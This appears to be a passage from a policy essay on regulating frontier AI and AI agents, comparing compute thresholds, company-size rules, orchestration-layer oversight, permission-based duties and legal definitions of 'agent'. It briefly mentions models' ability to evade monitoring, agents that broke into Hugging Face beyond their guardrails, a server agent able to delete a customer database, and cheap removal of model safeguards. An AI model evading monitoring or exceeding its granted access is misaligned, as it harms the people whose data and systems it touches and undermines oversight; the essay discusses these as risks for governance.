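Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网. Such tests can include a scaffold, so in principle they could cover an assembled agent. But the result would depend on which scaffold the testers chose and how hard they tried, and a company hoping to stay below a threshold has an incentive not to try hard. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure,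 even for specialists. Compute is also easier to predict before training than capability is, so it should probably remain the trigger for testing, with the test results determining any further duties.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. California and New York already use a revenue threshold, but only for companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. A law based only on the company could instead set a threshold for annual spending on AI development, which would cover young companies with a lot of investment and few customers.

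At $2 an hour for each chip, as in the earlier examples, the developer that trains five models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would spend about $11 million per model and about $56 million in total. No single model reaches a threshold in the EU or the US. A law covering companies that spend more than, say, $50 million a year on training would apply to the developer whether it merged the models, connected them with a scaffold or kept them for its own staff. It would also make distillation less useful as a way around the rules, because a large developer would have duties for its small models too.

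Somebody would have to decide which spending counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026) deal with a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, since they want to restrict the computing that AI companies use to make models more capable. They say that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest definition and very hard to evade. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their computing for safety, but they would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They treat small uses of computing as negligible, which is reasonable for slowing down the largest developers, but removing a model's safeguards can also take very little computing.

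The main weakness of regulating by company size is that the four-person company and the group that posts a fine-tuned model would have no duties, however dangerous their products. A defender could answer that most prominent agents use models from a few developers, so duties on those developers would indirectly affect much of the market. Those duties would probably help more with dangerous knowledge than with dangerous permissions.

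An article in Lawfare discusses supervising frontier AI developers through a self-regulatory organization, which it says the US executive branch is considering. The organization's rules would have the force of law and bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics expect either that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. The article proposes designing its governance carefully to address these concerns. The organization would still need a definition of "frontier AI developer" to determine its membership.

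### Supervising the coordination of agents

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift toward the "orchestration layer", the part of a system that coordinates several agents. They expect new risks to come from interactions between agents. They list eight functions of this layer, including splitting up a task, choosing an agent for each part, keeping shared memory, settling disagreements between agents and pausing for a person's approval.

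The list helps explain the idea's appeal. If a hiring pipeline ranks an applicant too low, the reason is often easier to find in the shared memory and the record of which agent did what than in any one of the models. The company that writes the coordinating software can also add a safeguard, such as an approval step, without anyone's help. Hacker and Holweg point out that agents with a narrow scope are cheaper to build and easier to reuse, so systems of several agents are likely to become more common.

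Pipelines would gain the most from this approach. The retailer's server agent can delete the customer database, but it might not be covered, because it is a single model in a loop with no other agents to coordinate. The approach could also cover too much. Sending easy jobs to cheaper models is one of the eight tasks, and a router that does only this poses very little risk. It is also unclear how the approach would apply to the mistranslated degree certificate, since each agent in that chain chose only the next one and nobody coordinated the whole.

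### Duties for actions and permissions

A law could be based on the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. Their survey matches actions to existing laws. For example, a customer-service agent that issues refunds has to meet transparency and data-protection rules, and the Cyber Resilience Act may apply to a coding agent if its code ends up in connected products.

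They offer this as a way to comply with current law. A legislature could go further and list the actions that create duties, such as paying out money, permanently deleting data or running code on other people's computers. Anyone who gave an agent one of these powers would have to limit it to what the job needs, keep a log and perhaps require approval for anything irreversible. Nannini and colleagues stress that limits on access should be enforced outside the model. A model may fail to follow an instruction not to delete files, but it can't delete them through an account that lacks permission to do so.

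Hacker and Holweg make a similar proposal for contracts. Under their "traffic light" system, the authorization an agent needs would depend on the risk of the task. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

This change fits the retailer's server agent best of the six, because it puts the duty on whoever grants administrator access. It would also cover the four-person company's office agent. A fine-tuned model has no permissions until someone connects it to tools, so the group that posts one online would have no duties. The rule also would not deal with the shopping agents that drive up the price of a medicine, since each purchase is permitted.

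The list would be difficult to draft. Codex has one tool for running commands, and that tool can edit a README, erase a folder or send files to a stranger. A rule about deletion would therefore cover nearly every coding agent, including those on hobbyists' laptops. Legislators could limit the rule to agents that can affect other people's data or machines, which seems a sensible compromise. They would also have to decide whether the same duties should apply to an ordinary backup script that deletes old files every night.

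### A legal definition of "AI agent"

A statute could instead name agents as a category. Osmond and Jego offer a definition that they assembled from the documentation of six developers. It can be tested on a thermostat, a coding agent such as Codex, and a conventional trading program that sells 100,000 shares in small lots over a day according to a formula:

| Part of the definition | Thermostat | Trading program | Coding agent |
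|---|---|---|---|
| "pursues defined goals" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perceives context, plans and carries out several steps | No, it doesn't plan | Arguably | Yes |
| Has access to tools, external systems and other agents | Only to a boiler | Only to an exchange | To tools, but not always to other agents |
| "minimal human intervention once objectives are set" | Yes | Yes | Only if approvals are off |
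| "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback" | No | No | Yes |
| "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails" | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The definition correctly excludes the thermostat. It also excludes the trading program, but mainly because nobody gives the program feedback, and the lack of feedback has little to do with how dangerous the program is. The definition is meant to cover the coding agent, but the agent's maker could argue that it falls outside because an agent that asks before every command involves more than minimal human intervention. "Minimal" is also a matter of degree, which is awkward for Osmond and Jego because they deny that autonomy comes in degrees.

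The part about guardrails is the most serious problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't operating within their prescribed limits, so on a literal reading they would have stopped being agentic AI when they became dangerous. A court would probably read the phrase as describing how developers design agents, but deleting it would be safer.

Nannini and colleagues describe agents in a way that avoids some of these problems. In their description, an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. Feedback from results is a better test than feedback from people, since an agent that checks invoices every night may get no comments for months. The trading program might meet this description, because it splits up a sale, uses the exchange and adjusts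 to what has sold. But Nannini and colleagues also require an agent to be an AI system, and the inference test would normally exclude a program that follows a fixed formula. This definition of "agent" would therefore have all the difficulties of the inference test.

Hacker and Holweg distinguish between tools that carry out steps only when a user prompts them and agents that act without specific permission. By that test, Codex might not be an agent when it adds a diagram at the user's request.

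Companies could also design products to fall outside any of these definitions. Osmond and Jego criticize regulators who reserve "agentic AI" for the most autonomous systems, arguing that this creates a safe harbor for simpler agents with the same tools. Osmond and Jego's own wording could have the same effect if a company added an approval button that users click without reading. A definition also imposes no duties by itself, so legislators would still have to decide what agents' providers must do.

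### Defining the risk and leaving "AI" undefined

A legislature could also describe the danger it wants to reduce, without mentioning AI. Colorado's 2026 act comes close, since its definition leaves AI out. A similar rule for the server agent might cover any software that can irreversibly change other people's data without a person's approval. Nobody would need to argue about whether the software infers, how much computing went into training its model or how many systems it contains. A rule about automated trading written this way could cover both a modern agent and the programs behind the Flash Crash.

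The drawback is that such a rule covers a lot of ordinary software. Colorado had to exclude things like spell-checkers by name, and a long enough list of exclusions starts to work like a definition. Legislators also have to identify the risk in advance, and those in Colorado named only decisions about people. A statute could easily name the risk that a fine-tuned model will explain how to make poisons, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether it poses that risk.

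### Leaving the definitions alone

A serious argument for leaving the definitions unchanged is that most agents already meet them. Nannini and colleagues say that the EU chose a definition based on what a system does so that legislators wouldn't have to revise it whenever the technology changed. Even Hacker and Holweg, who want a new kind of oversight, write that the AI Act's reference to autonomy "appears almost tailor-made for agents". They add that some of the Act's bans, including those on subliminal manipulation and social scoring, can apply to a general-purpose agent even if its provider never intended the banned use.

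On this view, companies lack guidance. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behavior while they run. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should help, and had aimed to finish them by the end of 2026. The risk management standard requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and the cybersecurity standard deals with the risks of tool use. But The Future Society, a policy organization that Nannini and colleagues cite, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

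Guidance can matter more than a new definition would. Hacker and Holweg argued in April that a general-purpose agent isn't high-risk unless its provider specifically intends a high-risk use, because otherwise the rule about people who give such a system a high-risk purpose would be redundant. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May take nearly the opposite position on agents sold for any task. If the Commission keeps that position and the courts accept it, many agents will become high-risk without a change to the definition of an AI system.

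Regulators could also settle smaller disputes without an amendment to the Act, which might take years. For example, Hacker and Holweg think that an agent that emails a restaurant needn't disclose that it is AI, because the person reading the email doesn't interact with the system directly. A regulator that disagreed could say so in one paragraph.

Enforcement has barely begun, too. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, and Colorado replaced its 2024 act before anyone could find out how well it worked. Legislators who rewrote the EU's definitions now would also be guessing which parts had failed.

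Osmond and Jego reply that a law which misdescribes agents will put duties on people who don't control the risk. Their complaint is more persuasive about the triggers than about the definition of an AI system, which clearly covers the retailer's server agent. But guidance can only interpret the triggers that legislators have written, so the Commission couldn't use it to require anyone to test the retailer's agent.
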